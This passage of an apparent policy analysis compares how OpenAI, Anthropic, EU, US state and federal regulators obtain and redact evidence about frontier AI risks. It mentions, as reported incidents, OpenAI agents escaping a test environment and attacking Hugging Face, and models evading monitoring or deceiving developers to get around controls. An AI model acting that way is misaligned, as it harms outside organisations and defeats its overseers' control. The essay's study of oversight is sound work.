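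Those terms are much closer to Amodei's pledge than the ones behind the November report. McCandlish said that work on that report began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it, so its redactions do not show how the new agreement works in practice. But they do suggest a possible dispute, because a training method that speeds up research is not obviously a detail of a model's architecture. METR could publish much of the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed in November if the company reads its list narrowly, but Anthropic could remove such evidence again if it treats the list as a set of examples.

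OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will write two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect those conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. TheZvi also quotes a rule about what employees tell Apollo. For example, Apollo may publish an engineer's claim that a monitoring system failed for a week if it can establish this independently, such as from the logs, or if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines and the logs are unavailable, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule guards against publishing an employee's mistake, but it also lets OpenAI keep an accurate account out of the report when no other evidence exists.

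METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, found a footnote in which OpenAI says the work will be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, using models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. TheZvi thought this looked much like contract work, and relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

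| Arrangement | Choice and payment | Scope | Evidence and interviewees | Redaction | Last word | Length of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI invited them; no fee, but free model use | Seven agreed questions; OpenAI set the dates | OpenAI supplied transcripts and added more on request | OpenAI: any non-public information | OpenAI on secrets; the researchers on conclusions, and on whether anything important was missing | Six days, extended twice by OpenAI |
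| METR on acceleration at Anthropic | Anthropic invited METR; no fee | Growth in capabilities, AI's share in it, and possible obstacles | Anthropic supplied most of what METR requested; some topics were off limits | Anthropic: any non-public information | Anthropic on evidence; METR on general conclusions | About 11 weeks |
| METR embedded at Anthropic | Anthropic chose METR; no fee | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic: limited areas, including some architecture details | METR | From October 2026 |
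| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI chose Apollo | Four agreed claims | OpenAI approves interviewees; Apollo may suggest names | OpenAI: confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Apollo on conclusions and the effect of redactions; OpenAI on unconfirmed staff statements | Four months |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI chose METR; no fee | One large training run; a second study of monitoring is planned | Samples of saved models, test results and monitoring records, within agreed limits | OpenAI: confidential information | METR, after redaction | First phase |
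| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI chose Transluce | OpenAI's alignment tests | Only what and whom OpenAI has approved | OpenAI: confidential information | Transluce, after redaction | First phase |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | OpenAI chose Goodfire | Monitoring and correcting training runs | "Deep access", not defined further | OpenAI: confidential information | Goodfire, after redaction; it reports mainly to OpenAI | First phase |

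Critics compared OpenAI's terms with Altman's promise of "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI employees' internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to staff. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That could discourage employees who have noticed something wrong from contacting Apollo. Tomek Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. He was one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, and had been the technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

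OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI had also said in September that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing, so the narrower terms are consistent with part of what it said that month.

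The critics are right about access, because someone who can speak only to approved staff and read no internal messages does not have employee-like access in any ordinary sense. But employees usually cannot publish what they learn, so editorial independence is a separate promise, and OpenAI came closer to keeping that one. Apollo's right to explain the effect of redactions is a clear improvement on the summary of the monitoring review.

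Anthropic's agreement looks better in both respects, but people still disagree about how much six evaluators can do. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand, who owns a security company, called the agreement the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, another security company, thought six people could not audit a frontier developer because they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Broad access makes that problem worse unless the team can choose what to ignore.

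### Letting a second reader rule on redactions

Even the best of these agreements lets the company decide, at least at first, what counts as confidential. One remedy is to send every redacted passage, in full, to a regulator or a second independent reviewer with the power to overrule the company. The trial judge in *Reynolds* tried something similar when he ordered the Air Force to show him its accident report.

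Anthropic showed METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). When Anthropic published a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again read the unredacted version and assessed the redactions, including their scope and whether it agreed with Anthropic's reasons for them. Readers can learn from this what an informed outsider thinks of the redactions, but METR's opinion does not oblige Anthropic to restore a passage.

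If a reviewer had the power to rule on redactions, the procedure could be fairly simple. The company would mark each passage it wanted to redact and state what harm publishing it would cause. The reviewer would read the whole report and then uphold the redaction, ask for a paraphrase, set a later release date, or order publication. If the company gave no specific reason by a deadline, the passage would go back into the report.

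The limit of 30 quotations in the Hugging Face report would be an easy case for the reviewer. OpenAI might have good reason to hide a quotation that reveals how it trains its models, but a fixed limit applies regardless of what the quotations reveal. The reviewer could ask OpenAI to justify withholding each quotation, and might restore many of them or find that the paraphrases were enough. The reviewer would need to hold back details of the vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring system until someone had verified the repairs.

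Anthropic's redactions would be harder to judge. If METR's full report stated that one new training technique accounted for a third of the year's progress, the reviewer could remove the technique's name and keep the fraction, so that other experts could check METR's reasoning. But if the surrounding text showed what kind of technique it was, competitors might use even the fraction to decide where to invest. The reviewer would need to understand the research well enough to judge this, and most people who understand it that well have ties to a developer.

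The reviewer would also need a rule for commercial harm. It could use the proportionality test in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, but the reviewer, rather than the company, would weigh the company's losses against the public's interest. Some genuine trade secrets would probably become public as a result, and companies could reasonably ask for a quick appeal before publication.

A private reviewer chosen by the company would face the same pressure as the first auditor. A regulator does not depend on being invited back, but it may want the secret kept as much as the company does. The regulator could publish how many redactions it upheld and overruled, so that outsiders would at least notice if it never disagreed with a company. Mowshowitz supports a blunter proposal from the journalist Kelsey Piper, that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report. That could work for one important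 document, but Congress is unlikely to have the time or expertise to rule on redactions regularly.

Adding another reader also adds another way for secrets to leak. The added risk is small if the reviewer reads the passages on the developer's premises, because the full report already exists there. It is larger if a government agency keeps copies from every developer in one system, which would be an obvious target for spies.

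The remedy would not cover information that the company never gave the auditor. Anthropic refused to supply some of the data METR asked for, which left no passage to restore, so the reviewer would also need to rule on refusals of access. The reviewer could not easily detect a finding that an auditor had toned down to stay on good terms with the company. The auditor could reduce this problem by sending the reviewer a complete draft before the company commented on it. The reviewer could then compare that draft with the published report and ask the auditor to explain any weakened findings.

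## What the law lets regulators see

When a developer refuses to give an auditor a document, the auditor can do little more than report the refusal. A public authority with regulator access (the legal power to demand documents, models or inspections) can penalise the developer for refusing. But it can demand only what the law allows, and laws on frontier AI differ widely. The European Union can demand a model's weights, while California mostly receives documents that developers write about themselves.

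### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", roughly the risk of serious harm across society. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses this risk, although the threshold is under review. A developer must notify the Commission when it is developing such a model, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. It must also assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office supervises these duties, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

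The European Commission's simplest power is to request information. Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, it can demand the documentation that the Act requires developers to keep, and anything else it needs to check compliance. The article has no exception for trade secrets. The Commission must state the purpose of its request, set a deadline and warn of the fines. The developer's lawyers may send the answer, but the developer remains responsible if it is incomplete or misleading.

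If the answers are insufficient, *Article 92* of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate the model, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can use its own staff or appoint outside experts.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission, when evaluating a model, demand source code, weights, access to the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. The Commission can also demand every level of access that the developer's employees have. Altman promised outside evaluators this employee-level access in September, but OpenAI's agreements did not provide it. The developer must not impose limits that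 seriously impede the evaluation.

The Commission may require the developer to switch off logs of what the evaluators do. This keeps the test questions secret from the developer. But the same logs could reveal that someone was using the evaluators' access to copy the weights, so the regulation allows the measure only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require.

Neither article gives the AI Office a right to search a model developer's offices or question its staff. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes such a right under Article 75a, but it applies to AI systems, meaning products built on models, and only where the AI Office is their sole supervisor. This gap is significant because someone investigating how a company responded to an escape might learn more from three engineers than from the weights, and a written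 answer checked by lawyers is a poor substitute for an interview.

### How the Commission must handle secrets

Article 78 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 78 Confidentiality*, requires authorities to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests. They may request only strictly necessary data, and they must secure it against intruders and delete it once they no longer need it. The duty of confidentiality does not stop them from issuing warnings.

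Deleting a developer's documents protects them from theft, but it could also destroy the evidence a later inquiry would need to judge whether the regulator had missed something. The regulator could reduce this problem by keeping its own findings and a hash of each deleted document, to check any copy the developer supplied later.

Once the Commission opens formal proceedings that could lead to a fine, it can require a company to justify each claim of confidentiality, document by document. The company may also have to supply a redacted version and describe each redacted item. If the company doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. The Commission can also overrule a claim because the information is not a business secret or because there is an overriding interest in disclosing it. The company has a week to object, and the Commission may then issue a reasoned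 decision that sets a date for disclosure.

This resembles the second reader who could overrule a developer's redactions of an audit report, but the procedure applies only in formal proceedings. Its main purpose is to let an accused company see the evidence against it, and it does not require the Commission to publish anything. Where the evidence contains another company's secrets, the Commission normally shows the unredacted documents only to named outside lawyers and experts. These lawyers and experts must report any job they take with the accused company or a competitor within three years of the investigation.

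*Article 101* lets the European Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing information or access. The same maximum applies to misleading answers, but only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if it finds initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

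### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta declined. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories give the AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each model by the time they release it. They may redact these documents only where national security law requires it. They publish summaries of them only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

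*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) points out that the model report must describe how the developer has used the model, including to develop and evaluate other models. Signatories must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days of learning of them, depending on severity, so a company with weak monitoring can report an incident long after it happens without breaking the rule.

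The Code also deals with secrecy inside a company. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), signatories must decide who oversees, owns, monitors and checks each risk, and give those people the resources they need, including access to information. A company that withheld incident reports from its own safety staff, as Ezell and Bucknall feared, would struggle to show that it met this requirement.

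### From Mythos Preview to the first binding requests

In spring 2026 the Commission could not yet enforce any of these powers. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May that the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview without gaining access to the model. OpenAI had volunteered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, and UK AISI had already tested Mythos Preview. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier would not say whether the Commission had formally asked Anthropic for access, so it is unclear whether Anthropic had refused a request.

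Regnier also gave no details when a journalist asked how the Commission would protect such access from thieves. A developer could reasonably want an answer before letting another institution use a model that writes working attacks. But the episode showed how little a regulator can do when access is voluntary. Officials responsible for protecting European computers knew less about the model than the companies Anthropic had chosen as partners.

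The Commission sent its first binding requests in late August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stopped people or AI systems from stealing the models, how much access outside evaluators received, and how the companies monitored models after release. The requests also covered copyright. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not say which companies had received the safety questions.

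OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient. Virkkunen later told Portuguese journalists that every company had answered, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

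The answers did not settle the number of incidents. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and what the effects in Europe were. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. If a company has no record of what an agent did, the Commission cannot obtain one through an information request.

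The Commission's authority over these incidents is also uncertain. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing, and Constantin reports lawyers' view that the Act's research exemption covers testing. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, which arguably includes a test in which an agent breaks into another company's computers. The Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, also state that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. If the courts read the exemption broadly, the Commission's strongest powers could begin only after the most dangerous period of a model's development.

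### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on publication. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

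A developer may redact published documents to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The rule partly meets two of the five conditions, because readers know that something is missing and are given some reason for it. But nobody outside the company automatically checks the reason, and a redaction for trade secrets can last indefinitely.

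| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What developers must report | Systemic-risk models and serious incidents; on request, anything needed to check compliance | A framework, summaries of internal-use risk, and critical safety incidents |
| Who receives it | The AI Office | The public receives the framework; the Office of Emergency Services receives the rest |
| What may be redacted | No trade-secret exception in answers to the Commission; business secrets in what others see | Trade secrets and security details in published documents |
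| Who may inspect | The AI Office or experts whom the Commission appoints | Nobody, under SB 53 itself |
| How the authority guards the material | Requests only necessary data, secures it and later deletes it | Limits access to staff who need it; the state's public records law does not apply |
| What follows a refusal | A fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | A civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which the Attorney General must seek in court |

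Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of incident qualify. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if this leads to death or injury. The second is loss of control of a model, if this causes death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

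On this wording, the attack on Hugging Face probably falls outside the definition. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and no public estimate of the damage comes near $1 billion. The provision on deception is harder to apply. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment through a software flaw, which is not clearly deception of the developer. Even if it were, OpenAI could argue that the attack did not materially increase catastrophic risk. The company is the first to decide whether an incident qualifies, and if it decides that one does not, the state may never learn of it. A better definition would include any unauthorised entry into an outside organisation's systems, even if nobody was hurt.

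New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows much of SB 53. Charnock and colleagues note that the New York act requires frameworks to cover the risk that a model used internally evades oversight, as well as confidential quarterly summaries on internal use. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. A new office within the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both states also protect employees who report certain risks.

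### Audit laws and the federal bill

SB 53 leaves the accuracy of a developer's documents largely untested. Other state proposals would address this with audits, and Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual ones. These would be more regular than EU evaluations, which happen only if the AI Office decides to start one. But a developer can train, use and replace a model within a year, so an annual audit is better for checking procedures than for checking a particular model. Its value would also depend on whether the auditor could choose the evidence and publish findings the developer disliked.

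California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have had the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify developers, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. This would give companies a strong reason to accept inspection, but it could also encourage them to look for the most lenient certifier, especially if certifiers competed for fees. AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and created a way for the public to report their misconduct. A register could help expose dishonest auditors, but it wouldn't help auditors get logs that a client refused to hand over.

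At the federal level, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is still a bill, so it gives no agency any power over developers. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). That may improve the prospects of a new bill. A federal law could extend the states' disclosure duties to the whole country, but it could also override them with weaker ones.

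### Trade secrets in a regulator's files

Trade secret law usually restricts what a regulator can publish more than what it can see. Under the federal Trade Secrets Act, an official who discloses a company's secrets without legal authority commits a crime. The Constitution sets another limit, which the US Supreme Court explained in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984).

Monsanto had to register its pesticides with the Environmental Protection Agency before it could sell them. To do so, it submitted health, safety and environmental data that it said had cost more than $23.6 million to produce. In 1978 Congress allowed the agency to disclose much of this data to the public and to use it in judging competitors' applications, sometimes in return for compensation. Monsanto argued that the government was taking its property.

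The Court agreed that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. Whether disclosure was a taking depended on what the law guaranteed when Monsanto submitted the data. Between October 1972 and September 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company marked as a trade secret. Monsanto could reasonably expect the agency to keep that data secret, so disclosing it could be a taking. The law gave no such guarantee before October 1972. After the law changed in 1978, Monsanto knew the terms and chose to submit data in return for permission to sell its products. Even where disclosure was a taking, the remedy was compensation, and the Court did not block the disclosure.

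Before an authority collects information, legislators should decide what it may publish. If California promises to keep summaries of internal use confidential and later decides to publish those it has already received, developers will have a much stronger claim against publication than if the law had provided for it from the start.

The Court also explained in a *Monsanto* footnote which losses count. A company may have a claim if disclosure lets competitors copy its work. If disclosure reveals that a product has harmful side effects and customers stop buying it, the lost profit does not come from the loss of a trade secret. This supports publishing a finding that a model helps people make weapons while withholding the model's training method, since the company would have great difficulty claiming compensation for embarrassment.

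The ruling may protect AI disclosure laws less well than pesticide laws, because no American law requires a developer to obtain a licence before selling a model. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made cigarette companies' secret ingredient lists public, even though the companies knew about the law when they sold their products. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court distinguished permission to sell dangerous pesticides from the ordinary freedom to sell raisins. A developer could argue that selling software is more like selling raisins, while a state could reply that a model able to break into computers or help with a biological weapon is more like a pesticide. The dispute matters most for laws that force companies to publish their methods, and much less for those that let an official read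 them in confidence.

### What the laws miss about internal deployment

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Code of Practice all cover internal use to some extent. Charnock and colleagues found that neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies what developers should disclose about that use. They propose questions about the models' capabilities, their uses, the safeguards and the company's internal rules. Their list covers models used for "privileged" work such as AI research, producing training data and maintaining core systems, even if customers can also use them. A rule limited to unreleased models would miss a public model given special access inside the company.

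Regulators would start by asking an AI company four questions. How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public models? What safeguards apply to the internal models? Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees them? What share of the changes to its training process does a human expert review, and how?

SB 53 partly answers the questions about safeguards and worrying behaviour, because a company's framework must explain how it handles models that get around oversight. But it doesn't require the company to report what share of changes people review. If experts reviewed 95% of the changes at one company and 10% at another, both could send California a summary that describes the risk as low, and the official reading them would not learn of the difference. The EU's model report should show that a company used a model to develop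 other models, but it need not give the share reviewed either, and regulators receive it only when a model goes on the market.

A further weakness of SB 53 is that it requires a summary of "any" assessment of internal risk, so a company that assesses less has less to summarise. This is the problem of missing evidence that Ezell and Bucknall described. The company would still have to follow its own published framework, so it could not safely promise frequent assessments and then skip them, but it could write a framework that promised few.

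Charnock and colleagues accept that some disclosures could do harm. If a company disclosed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, rivals might speed up their own work. Details of how it monitors its models could help people, or the models themselves, evade that monitoring. They therefore suggest publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. Some facts carry almost no risk. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that it tested Mythos Preview for 24 hours for signs of misalignment before allowing wide internal use. This helps outsiders judge the company's caution without giving a thief anything useful.

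One proposal is for companies to report whenever their internal use of models changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. This would be better than a fixed quarterly schedule, under which a company could start using a far more capable model the day after sending its summary and not report it until the next quarter. But the company would decide what counts as significant, and frequent changes could encourage hurried reports.

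Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot easily verify such reports without access to the models, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, since regulators can later use published documents against them. The Volkswagen case suggests this view is too optimistic, because the company left its cars' test mode out of its applications to regulators. A written record helps regulators punish a false statement after other evidence has exposed it, but does little to expose it.

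Outside inspection can uncover new vulnerabilities. David Rein of METR found several when he spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, according to Charnock and colleagues. METR has also published a risk assessment after Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, but all four companies took part voluntarily. The EU could demand similar access unless the research exemption prevents it, but SB 53 does not give California that power.

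### Objections to giving regulators more access

Sharing secrets with a regulator creates another place from which they can leak. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency disclosed that hackers had broken into its systems and reached documents about the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. Some of the documents later appeared online, and the agency said that some of those had been altered in ways that could undermine trust in vaccines. Officials can also leak secrets by accident, as when a US government employee exposed access to xAI's internal models in 2025.

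These cases are a strong argument against a central store of model weights and attack transcripts. They are a weaker argument against inspection on the developer's own computers, which the EU's rules permit. The Commission could test a model there and keep only its findings. It would still have to protect its staff's access. The public doesn't need every detail of those precautions to have confidence in them, but the Commission should explain them in general terms, which it would not do in May.

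A second difficulty is expertise. The legal right to inspect a model's weights may be of little use to a regulator that cannot interpret the model's internal activity. Such a regulator may have to trust the developer's account, as the surveillance court trusted the NSA's. UK AISI's tests of Mythos Preview show that a government body can do this work, at least when the developer cooperates. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, civil society groups and researchers have urged the EU to build the capacity to check developers' statements about computing power and test results.

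The Commission can hire experts, but requiring them to be independent narrows the choice. Before appointing a person or organisation, it must consider whether they have had a contract with any developer during at least the previous 12 months. Many of the best-qualified evaluators have worked with OpenAI or Anthropic. The rule doesn't exclude them automatically, which seems sensible, but the Commission will sometimes have to choose between an evaluator with experience of frontier models and one with no ties to their developers. It could instead appoint both to work together and publish the first evaluator's ties.

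Regulators may also come to see things as the companies do. Economists call this capture, and it is a danger where officials depend on companies for information. The FAA's reliance on Boeing's staff is a warning. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had not sent the August requests to every developer because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them. The Commission may only have been avoiding asking for the same information twice, but close dialogue with companies can also make officials reluctant to fine them.

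The AI Act offers some protection by letting others besides the AI Office raise concerns. The scientific panel can issue an alert, and businesses that build on a model can file a complaint. The Commission must hear the complainant's views before closing proceedings that began with such a complaint. American states can also investigate the same company for their own reasons, as California has done with OpenAI. Europe's lack of frontier developers, which The Decoder presents as a weakness, also gives European officials less reason to shield a national champion. There has been too little enforcement so far to show whether these protections work.

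Even a capable and independent regulator may leave the public uninformed, as CMS at first did with Theranos's patients. Confidential summaries of internal AI use could create the same problem. An official in Sacramento could read that a model has evaded monitoring while the companies that use that model hear nothing.

SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring the Office of Emergency Services to publish anonymised, combined incident information in an annual report starting in 2027. Anonymity will be hard to preserve because so few companies qualify as large frontier developers, so the office may publish very little. The office could at least publish the number of incident reports, how many arrived late, and how many incidents officials first heard about from someone other than the developer. None of those numbers would help an attacker, and the last would show how well the reporting rules were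 working.

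## Secret government review of AI models

State and European regulators keep some of developers' secrets under published laws, but the US federal government examines frontier models before release under rules it has not published. President Trump set up this review in Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. An executive order instructs federal agencies and cannot by itself place new legal duties on companies.

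### What the order provides

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave three departments 60 days to design the review. They were the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The departments formally share the work, but the NSA's director sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and some commentators call the group NSA-led.

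The threshold depends on how well a model can attack or defend computers. The agencies measure this with a classified set of tests and share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not provide for testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

A participating developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure and need time to strengthen their defences. The 30 days therefore end when the first partners receive the model, which may be long before the public does. The developer and the government choose these partners together.

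All of this is voluntary. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, and it gives nobody a right to sue over how officials carry it out. Just Security argued that a compulsory permit system would need a statute and that courts would quickly block one created without it.

The order classifies the tests but not the framework, the document that sets out how companies and the government work together. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the coverage threshold is classified too. The framework should cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and the choice of trusted partners. Policymakers had expected to read it, but a White House official told Axios that the framework's unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it to everyone.

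### How the review has worked

The government was influencing releases before the order. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the White House had asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos. Officials feared that the model's abilities would reach people who would misuse them. They also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both the government and more customers. Transformer noted that the White House had no specific authority to block a release, so Anthropic could in theory have refused.

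On 12 June, ten days after the administration signed the order, the Commerce Department applied binding export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026). MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that Anthropic had to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The Center for American Progress reports that the whole public lost access, perhaps because Anthropic could not check each user's nationality. The shutdown lasted nineteen days, according to policy consultant Michelle De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026).

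On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had asked it to limit the release, and Altman wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release. De Mooy counted about 100 organisations with approved access that summer and found no published criteria for choosing them.

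The Center for American Progress calls this de facto licensing, meaning that companies behave as if they need permission although no law requires it. The centre is openly hostile to the administration, and it infers that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI may also have shared the government's worries about security. The centre accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate.

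Public information about testing shrank at the same time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, used to publish assessments of what models could do. Within days of the order, the administration reportedly told it to stop. Gizmodo, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, linked the instruction to growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

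The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three unnamed sources who said that only participating companies would see the details. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that open-source developers had largely been left out, and that a coalition of left and right wanted the document published. A large company that has read the rules can plan a release around them, which gives it an advantage over small competitors that have to guess what the rules are.

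The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) reports, citing leaks to Axios, that the review covers closed models but not open-source ones. If so, the gap is serious, because a check before release matters most for open models. A company can withdraw a closed model after discovering a danger, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October. The administration had begun to publish other material by then, and on 16 October the NSA, CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in AI training and testing. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise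 its operator's policies, controls or security measures. This definition is much broader than California's because it does not require death or injury. It would probably cover the escapes at OpenAI, but the practices do not oblige anyone to report incidents.

Also in October, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force started work with a 120-day time limit and told developers to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The task force's chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence.

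Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked staff at the testing unit, since renamed CAISSI, to report informally to a White House office, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. Critics fear that the office could change or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think the move could bring the unit more attention and money, which it needs. The unit has no permanent director, and its annual budget of $10 million is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

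### The case for secrecy

Officials have explained little of this in public, but there are good reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to fail them to avoid review, much as Volkswagen's software responded to a published emissions test schedule. Questions posted online may also end up in the training data of later models, making those models' scores less reliable. Foreign governments could learn from the tests which kinds of attack the NSA can recognise.

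Detailed results can be dangerous too. Attackers who read that a model broke into a particular water-treatment system would learn that the system was weak and which model to use against it. If the NSA had built the test around a flaw that only it knew about, the results could reveal the flaw.

These reasons do not apply to most of what the framework is supposed to contain, such as deadlines, eligibility rules and descriptions of how officials protect a company's secrets, because nobody could use that information to attack a computer. The reasons apply only partly to CAISI's reports, which could have stated that a model had a dangerous ability without describing the test.

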